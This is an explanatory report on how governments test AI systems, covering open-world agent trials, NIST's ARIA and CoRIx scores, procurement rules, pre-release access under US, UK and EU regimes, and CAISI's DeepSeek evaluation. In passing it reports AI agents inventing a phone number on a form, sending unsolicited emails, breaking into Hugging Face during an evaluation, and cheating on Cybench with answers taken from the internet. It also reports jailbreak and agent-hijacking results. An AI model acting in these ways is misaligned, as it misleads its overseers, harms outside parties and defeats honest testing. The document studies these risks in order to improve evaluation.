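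One proposal is to add "open-world evaluations", in which the evaluator gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually involving real websites and real people, and studies the full record of what the agent did. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they document each intervention.

In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was easier than the administrative work, which was similar to dealing with a government department. The agent had to obtain certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and wait for a reviewer. It submitted a breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

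People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The exercise cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest went on repeated checks for a reply from Apple, until the agent, without being asked, found a cheaper way to check.

The record also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, which a pass mark would have hidden. The agent had asked for help with the login details, so the researchers couldn't have predicted that it would not ask this time. They suspect their instructions played a part, because they had told the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help. Apple still approved the app, which also had a sound switch that did nothing. An agent in a benefits office might similarly invent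 a missing date on a claim, and the claim might go through.

If an agent succeeds in a single trial, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 100 per cent (Wilson interval). Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models and are hard to repeat, and recommend them mainly for finding out what agents can do under favourable conditions. An agency needs to know how the agent performs under ordinary conditions, so it would have to change the method. It could run the agent on a few dozen closed cases from start to finish, give it only the help that staff would normally give, and have experienced caseworkers read the records.

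A May 2026 survey of similar experiments found that agents did well on long programming tasks, but the tasks they could handle by looking at a screen and clicking were 10 to 100 times shorter. Models may have improved since then. Still, if an agent can only use an agency's old case system through its screen, the agency should test the agent on that system, not on a modern substitute.

Testing in real settings also exposes outsiders to the system's mistakes. In an earlier project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend a trial run before the test and a second agent to watch for trouble during it. An agency can also keep the system from sending letters or payments until the test is over.

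### ARIA's three levels of testing

NIST's ARIA programme tests applications with people as well as with fixed prompts. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe such complex systems. In ARIA's pilot (NIST, 2025), testers used three applications that stood in for more serious ones. One had to discuss TV series without revealing the plot, much as an agency's assistant must protect private information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, a proxy for personalisation risks such as harmful bias. A travel planner had to avoid stating false information with confidence.

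Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning their own trip, and filled in a questionnaire. An application could break the rules by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing forbidden information. Counting both as violations would be useful for public services, where an assistant that refuses to explain an entitlement can do as much harm as one that explains it wrongly.

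Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST combined their judgements with the testers' answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The published example scores are below.

| Level | Travel planner | TV series | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
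| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers an application that does a different job. Comparing the results within a column is more informative. The travel planner looked almost free of risk when tested with fixed prompts, and problems appeared only when people used it. The meal planner showed the opposite pattern. Its fixed prompts asked about nut allergies and coeliac disease, and ordinary users may rarely have raised anything so difficult. An agency that ran only one kind of test would have missed the main problem in one of the two applications.

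Each overall score on the index equals the worst of the three level scores, so a good result at one level can't cancel a bad one at another. If NIST had averaged the levels, the meal planner's score would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. But within the red-teaming and field levels, the index averages the annotators' and testers' ratings. In the travel planner's field test, annotators gave 3.06 and testers 1.67, which average to 2.36. People using a travel planner may not know that a bus route is wrong, just as a claimant may not know that advice about a deadline is wrong. An agency that cares most about such errors would do better to keep the expert annotators' rating separate.

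Experts can't always tell whether an application has broken its rules either. In one set of 741 annotator answers to that question, 111 were undecided. NIST plans to work on weighting the items and carrying uncertainty through to the final score, which the published examples don't do. Its evaluation plan says that ARIA is not a certification programme, so an agency can use the method but can't treat a CoRIx score as certification.

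### Building a test from parts

Under NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, an organisation chooses events and tools that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. To test software that screens job applications, an agency might hold one event where the software is tried on old applications and another where recruiters use it for a week. The Blocks might be missed candidates, time saved and differences between groups.

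The framework is meant for everything from simple statistical models to agents. That flexibility makes it useful to many agencies, but two agencies testing the same product could get results that can't be compared. NIST seems aware that the draft may have gaps, since it asked for examples of testing that the framework doesn't adequately address.

NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes probes that could supply some of the data by checking an agent's report while the agent is writing it. A language model compares every cited claim with its source to check whether the source supports it, whether the agent has left out important qualifications, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. For example, the probe should flag the claim if the agent writes "proves" where the source has "suggests". Staff also get a record of where each statement came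 from.

The probe would catch many of the rules invented by an assistant that answers from official leaflets, but it would miss an outdated leaflet because it treats the source as correct. As with any AI grader, the agency would also have to check a sample of the verdicts by hand. NIST has so far built a demonstration that works with a fixed set of documents.

### Testing as a condition of purchase

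In the United States, the main rules on testing before use come from an April 2025 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. They apply to "high-impact" AI, which Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A tool that recommends which claims to reject would probably count, while one that books staff travel probably wouldn't. An assistant that only explains eligibility rules is harder to classify, because it makes no decisions, but a person it wrongly tells they are not eligible may never apply.

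For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. They had 365 days to document that they were doing so. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver. The agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply. The tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, so a published benchmark score alone would hardly be enough.

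CAISI's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) could give agencies some of the methods they need. NIST says the two bodies will write guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and create tools for measuring its performance afterwards. By June, more than 25 agencies were using USAi, GSA's platform for trying out AI, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). Good shared tests would help many agencies at once, but a fault in one would also mislead many of them. When the agreement was announced, GSA did not answer questions about its scoring criteria or whether it would publish results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

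GSA has also required a testing clause in new contracts since 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated assessments of a contractor's language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must give notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse or less truthful. Agencies need this notice because a developer can update a model after they have tested it. But a contractor can only report problems it has noticed, so an agency should keep its test cases and run them again after every update.

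The clause lets the government test for some things that are poorly defined. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports testing for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Officials could use the term to reject a vendor whose output they dislike, and two testers who define it differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same answers. An earlier draft of the clause, from June, would have let the government withhold its benchmarks and methods from the contractor before testing, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Secrecy makes a test harder to cheat on, but contractors can't prepare for it if the standard is also vague.

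### Testing for discrimination

An average can also hide worse service for some of the public. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 claimants, 900 from one group and 100 from another. If it is right for 92 per cent of the larger group and 72 per cent of the smaller, it is right for 90 per cent overall. The agency will notice the gap only if it reports results by group, and it needs enough people in the smaller group to measure the gap well. With 100 people, the margin of error on the 72 per cent figure is about nine points either way.

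Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), told NIST that its draft guidance on benchmarks says too little about this. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the group applied the draft to its own test. NFHA asked several language models to recommend homes to buyers and looked for racial bias and steering (directing people towards or away from certain areas because of their race). It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who follows the rest of the guidance perfectly can still miss discrimination if detecting it isn't one of the test's objectives.

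The groups want evaluators of high-stakes systems to look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means the system gives different outputs to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race. An agency can test for it by running the same file twice with only that detail changed. Disparate impact means outcomes are worse for one group even though the system applies the same rule to everyone. For instance, a screening tool that marks down gaps in employment may reject more women without using an applicant's sex. Changing one detail won't reveal this, so the agency has to compare outcomes across many real cases.

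NFHA also asks for benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing, lending and employment, and for monitoring after deployment. Its own test shows that automated scoring isn't enough, because people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed. The group also warns that a test can stop working if a company withdraws the model that does the grading.

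The OMB memo directs federal agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination, but NIST's draft doesn't explain how to test for it. The draft is general guidance on running benchmarks, so it can't cover every field in detail. A general bias benchmark is a poor substitute for specific guidance, because the best-known one, BBQ, seems to measure reading comprehension more than bias.

The final version of the guidance is the obvious place for NIST to respond to both NFHA and the Princeton researchers. The International Network was still citing the draft in July 2026.

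## How do governments test frontier models with their developers?

A government that wants to test a model before its release needs the developer's help, because nobody else can run it. The developer can also supply a version without safeguards, access to the model's internal workings, and engineers who know how to get good results from the model. But developers usually know much less than governments about how hostile states and terrorist groups operate, since much of that knowledge is secret.

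Intelligence agencies know which methods real attackers use and which defences stop them. Weapons laboratories employ specialists who can tell whether an answer about a dangerous material is right, and they have buildings and computers cleared for classified work. A company that wrote its own test of nuclear weapons knowledge would have to guess what many of the questions should be, and the law might forbid it to hold the correct answers.

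The work on nuclear risk shows how governments and developers can cooperate without sharing everything. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear information. The agency couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, so it drew up a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates suspicious conversations from ordinary ones, such as a student's questions about reactors.

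### Levels of access

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government environment or receiving a model for security tests. These arrangements support very different conclusions. The table is ordered from the least access to the most. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

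| Access | What it allows a tester to do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer would | How the released product treats ordinary users |
| Pre-release version, safeguards on | Run the same tests before launch | How the product will probably behave, while the developer can still change it |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | See the model attempt dangerous tasks | What it could do for somebody who gets past the safeguards |
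| Full reasoning records | Read the model's working as well as its answers | Whether it refused, cheated, made a mistake or mentioned being tested |
| Weights | Retrain the model, study its internal activity and run it without the developer | What a thief could do with it, and whether it behaves differently when the tester suppresses signs of test awareness |

For a security agency, removing the safeguards matters most, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Reasoning records help explain a score, though they are incomplete. Many companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a paid subscription doesn't give an outside tester the same access.

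Access to a model's weights gives the tester the most freedom, but the weights are also a developer's most valuable secret, and a government that holds a copy creates another place where spies could steal them. The government also needs a lot of computing power to run the model, and engineers who can get it to work as well as the developer does. If they can't, the government's copy may perform worse than the developer's, and the test will understate the danger.

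Even a tester with access to a model without safeguards may have to send each question to the developer's servers. That rules out classified questions unless the developer installs a copy of the model in a secure facility or has its own staff and computers cleared for classified work.

### The American agreements

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they didn't require anyone to tell the public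 about the tests. They also didn't cover the other frontier developers.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers with such agreements to five. According to NIST, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so specialists can use questions they could not send to a company's ordinary servers.

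Most of those specialists work outside CAISI, which has few staff. CAISI reaches them through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that it set up in November 2024 and convenes. The first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. Members can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback. For example, a CAISI engineer can record that an agent broke into a simulated network, and a taskforce member who defends military networks can judge whether the same method would work on those networks.

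The system was in regular use, with more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that count doesn't measure how thorough they were. Ten tests with several weeks of elicitation each would be much more informative than 40 one-day checks, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. They have also had less information since June, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A senator asked about reports of the change in *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office.

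CAISI is also short of money. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work. But a small team that must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, foreign models and purchasing methods will have to skip some tests.

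CAISI also doesn't decide what happens after a test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took both off the market for a time. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Transformer concludes that the test results had little influence on the decision.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a new testing arrangement. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, in charge. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

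Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Read strictly, it has the NSA's director choose only the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Defense One and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), take it to mean that the director also decides which models reach the threshold, and the Federation objects to one official having both jobs.

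If the benchmark were public, attackers would learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous, and developers could train models on its questions. Because the benchmark is secret, however, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

The label itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, as saying that developers can't see or contest the benchmark and can only refuse access. In practice, a developer has more control before release than this suggests, because the NSA can't test a model it doesn't have. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it as any other customer could.

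The clause covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements are broader, so the order doesn't replace them.

Under clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. They might be operators of power grids or hospitals, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar model.

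The government's access period ends when the first trusted partner gets the model. News reports often describe it as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests that it lasts until the public launch. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks on 1 October and to everybody on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September at the earliest and would end a month before the public launch. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offers three days still takes part.

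Thirty days is enough time for some tests but not for others. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. Eleven runs of that length would take almost 20 days one after another, but evaluators with enough computing power can do them in parallel in two days. They would also need time to improve the set-up and read the transcripts. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis, so a trial like it could not fit into 30 days.

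The same clause makes access subject to terms on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. The limits on use may be especially important to developers, because the NSA is a customer as well as a tester. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA is already using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Without an agreed limit, a model supplied for a safety test could also be used for such work.

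Clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for AI models. The government can still use any powers it has under other laws, so the clause is narrower than the ban on licensing that some accounts describe. A later section adds that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a developer who thought officials had broken clause (c) couldn't sue under the order alone.

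### The framework since August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor, and briefed companies a few days later. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tests assess models' offensive cyber abilities. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, but an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

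The public therefore knows about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This sounds broader than the cyber threshold in the order, but outsiders cannot check how the two relate. Fortune (2026) adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and that a mix of administration officials, not a single agency, will review them.

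Tests of a nearly finished model describe the version people will use, which matters because UK AISI has found that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of one model. But a developer who learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason not to delay. Testing at this stage is also too late to catch earlier dangers inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents in training and testing. They include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

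The framework leaves out open-weight models, including American ones. This changes little for Chinese models, since their developers had no reason to submit them anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The case for leaving out American open-weight models is weaker. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's, but nobody can withdraw it if the test goes badly, so testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones.

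There is little evidence that companies use the framework. In late August Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but named none of them, and Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither companies nor officials have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Altman's statement confirms one review but doesn't show what the government tested, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

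The administration has since sought other commitments. By the end of 2026, technology companies that signed a voluntary accord in September are to have an outside auditor and an internal team checking how safe their models are, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### British access and European powers

UK AISI has no legal right to a model either. It relies on long-standing arrangements with developers, its reputation for useful work and close links with the rest of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. These allowed it to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but in September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

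AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gave two reasons: the administration wants to secure American systems before partners receive the models, and "they're American companies".

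AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so its loss of access was not permanent or complete. But the episode shows that a tester abroad depends on the developer's government as well as the developer. AISI could do nothing about the request except ask both to reconsider. Even a delay of a few weeks can matter, because British hospitals face the same attackers as American ones and would have less warning.

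Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained from the provider are not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

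A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers also apply to American developers that sell in Europe.

The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power to evaluate models is mainly useful after release. The Commission must give reasons for a request and set a deadline, and the provider can contest a fine in court. These safeguards make the process fairer to the provider but too slow when a minister needs a warning within a week. The Act also doesn't give the Commission secret threat intelligence, most of which belongs to national governments.

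| | CAISI | NSA, under the order | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary framework | Voluntary arrangements | Law |
| Usual timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Often before release | Mainly after release |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the agreements | No penalty in the order | No penalty | Fine or restrictions |
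| Main subject | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Cyber capabilities | Frontier risks generally | Compliance and systemic risks |

### Voluntary or compulsory access

Voluntary access is quicker to arrange than access required by law. The US institute signed its first agreements less than a year after the government announced it would be created, whereas the EU's law came into force in August 2024 and its powers over general-purpose models took another two years to take effect. Voluntary terms are also easier to change. If agents start to need longer tests, CAISI and a company can agree to them without waiting for a legislature.

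Supporters also expect developers to be more candid. Developers already supply versions with reduced safeguards, although no law requires it, and their engineers can explain which prompts and tools work best. A company that fears a fine might have lawyers review each answer and supply only what the law requires. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it with frontier models, because the Commission has had its powers only since August. Even under the voluntary American framework, the Congressional Research Service expects companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and their own red-teaming results.

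One weakness of this testing is that developers can refuse to take part. Those with the most to hide may be the most likely to refuse, so the tests could cover only careful developers. The Congressional Research Service says the American scheme could also miss a danger if its criteria for covered models are too narrow or its review is too short. Even a developer that takes part can leave the tester too little time if it controls the timetable. Evaluators may hesitate to complain if they need access to the developer's next model.

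American practice in 2026 didn't fit neatly into either category. Commerce imposed its export controls on Mythos and Fable ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing scheme. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). In July the administration approved a broad launch.

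The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to start with a limited launch. Still, a company that has just seen a rival lose access to its customers would hesitate to refuse a request from the same officials.

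This kind of pressure has most of the disadvantages of compulsion without the protections of a law. The developer can't safely refuse, but it has no published standard to meet, no fixed deadline for an answer and no clear way to appeal. It also has a reason to be less frank, because anything it reveals could lead to another ban. The Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use has probably made that company less trusting.

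A legal right of access would stop developers from refusing to share their models, but it wouldn't make the tests good. In September 2026, UK AISI had the larger team and more money, but American testers had access to Mythos 5.1. Reliable results require both staff and access to the model, and a law can guarantee only access. It could require developers to provide a version without safeguards for a minimum period and leave anything further, such as help with elicitation, to be agreed between developers and testers. Testers would then lose less when relations with the developer worsened.

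### Private questions for a private model

Governments and developers sometimes disagree about access because the government doesn't want the developer to see its test questions and the developer doesn't want the government to hold its model weights. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

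OpenMined's existing software lets an outside researcher study data that stays on its owner's computers. The researcher writes a program using made-up data in the same format as the real data, then sends it to the owner. The owner checks what the program does, runs it on the real data and sends back only the agreed results. In an AI evaluation, the developer would keep the model and the tester would send the program that runs the test. This protects the model, but the developer could still read any test questions sent with the program.

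A secure enclave can protect both sides. This is a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted from everyone else, including the owner of the machine. The test would run roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will put the questions to the model and mark the answers.
2. The enclave produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, and each side checks it.
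3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result that both sides agreed on.
5. The enclave erases the weights and the questions.

The program can also publish a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the model changes. The tester can later ask for the hash of the released model and compare the two. If they match, the developer released exactly what the government tested. This would be especially useful when a company submits a model a few weeks before launch and keeps working on it.

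The method still requires trust in the company that makes the chip, and researchers have found ways to get secrets out of earlier enclaves. Computing directly on encrypted data relies on mathematics instead of special hardware, but it is currently far too slow for a frontier model. With either method, running an agent is harder than marking a questionnaire, because the agent's tools and simulated network would also have to fit inside the protected environment.

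Privacy also conflicts with the quality of the test. A score out of 500 can take only 501 values, so it can't leak much of the developer's secret from the enclave. Full transcripts reveal much more, and a test program could be written to hide parts of the weights in them. But without transcripts, an evaluator can't explain a low score. One compromise is to let a few people trusted by both sides read the transcripts in a secure room. Another is to have a second model inside the enclave sort the failures into agreed categories and release only the totals, though someone would first have to check that model's judgements against human ones.

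Private methods therefore suit a fixed set of secret questions better than an open-ended search for what a model can do. A tester could improve the prompts and tools using practice questions that the developer is allowed to see, and keep the enclave for the final, secret set. This would follow the usual advice to separate practice items from scored ones, and the developer's engineers could help with elicitation without learning what the government most wants to know.

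## Who can check a government's evaluation?

An official who relies on a test result also relies on dozens of choices the tester made, and honest testers get some of them wrong. OpenAI helped select the problems in SWE-bench Verified and audited the faulty ones 18 months later. CAISI discovered cheating on its own tests only when it went back through old records.

To check a result, an outsider first needs the methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an open-weight Chinese model, explains that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the developer's prompt. A laboratory that repeated the tests without this prompt might accuse CAISI of inflating the scores. The report prints the prompt, so the laboratory could quickly find the cause of the difference.

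Records of each run also help reviewers check an evaluation, because they can show whether a model cheated. Because NIST's CAISI had kept its Cybench transcripts, it could search them for answers that models had taken from the internet. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the two DeepSeek models it checked. A comparison between countries is unfair if only one side's models cheat. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score.

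A second tester can show how much a score depends on who runs the test. CAISI's report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24 per cent. The difference is small and may come from chance or a change in the set-up. Two institutes that work together are a weaker check than two that work separately, since a fault in shared software would affect both.

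The people who set a standard shouldn't also decide whether a model meets it. An office with both jobs could move the threshold after seeing a score. Even if it never did, nobody else would be able to notice a badly chosen threshold. This is why the Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director's double role under Executive Order 14409.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known dispute over a government evaluation began on 30 September 2025, when CAISI published its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI also wrote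 its own censorship test because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

| Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
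| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of malicious requests, and the American models 8 per cent |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Readers can compare his statement with the scores. CAISI published the following percentages that December, when it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

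| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
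| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on every benchmark, by large margins in cyber. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and narrowly on GPQA, and it beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks. An agency that wants to run a model on its own computers could download V3.1 or gpt-oss, but not GPT-5. For that agency, it would be wrong on most of these tests to describe V3.1 as "trailing far behind". The scores also help to interpret the figure of 20 per cent, since Opus 4 solved 22 per cent more problems than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which is a gap of 12 percentage points.

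### What critics said

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes open models with few restrictions and discloses this interest to his readers. Some of his criticisms are stronger than others.

Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private benchmarks, as is usual when test data is kept secret, but anyone can rerun the public ones.

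Hartford also complains that the report blurred different ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends users' questions to servers in China, but people who run the downloaded model themselves can keep their data on their own computers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI tested the downloaded weights. The findings on hijacking and jailbreaking therefore apply to people who run the model themselves, but those tests don't measure what happens to data sent to China. Hartford adds that the report contains no evidence of hidden backdoors.

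He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since it included gpt-oss. But one American open-weight model is not much to compare against. With more, a reader could tell whether weak safeguards are specific to Chinese models or common among open-weight models.

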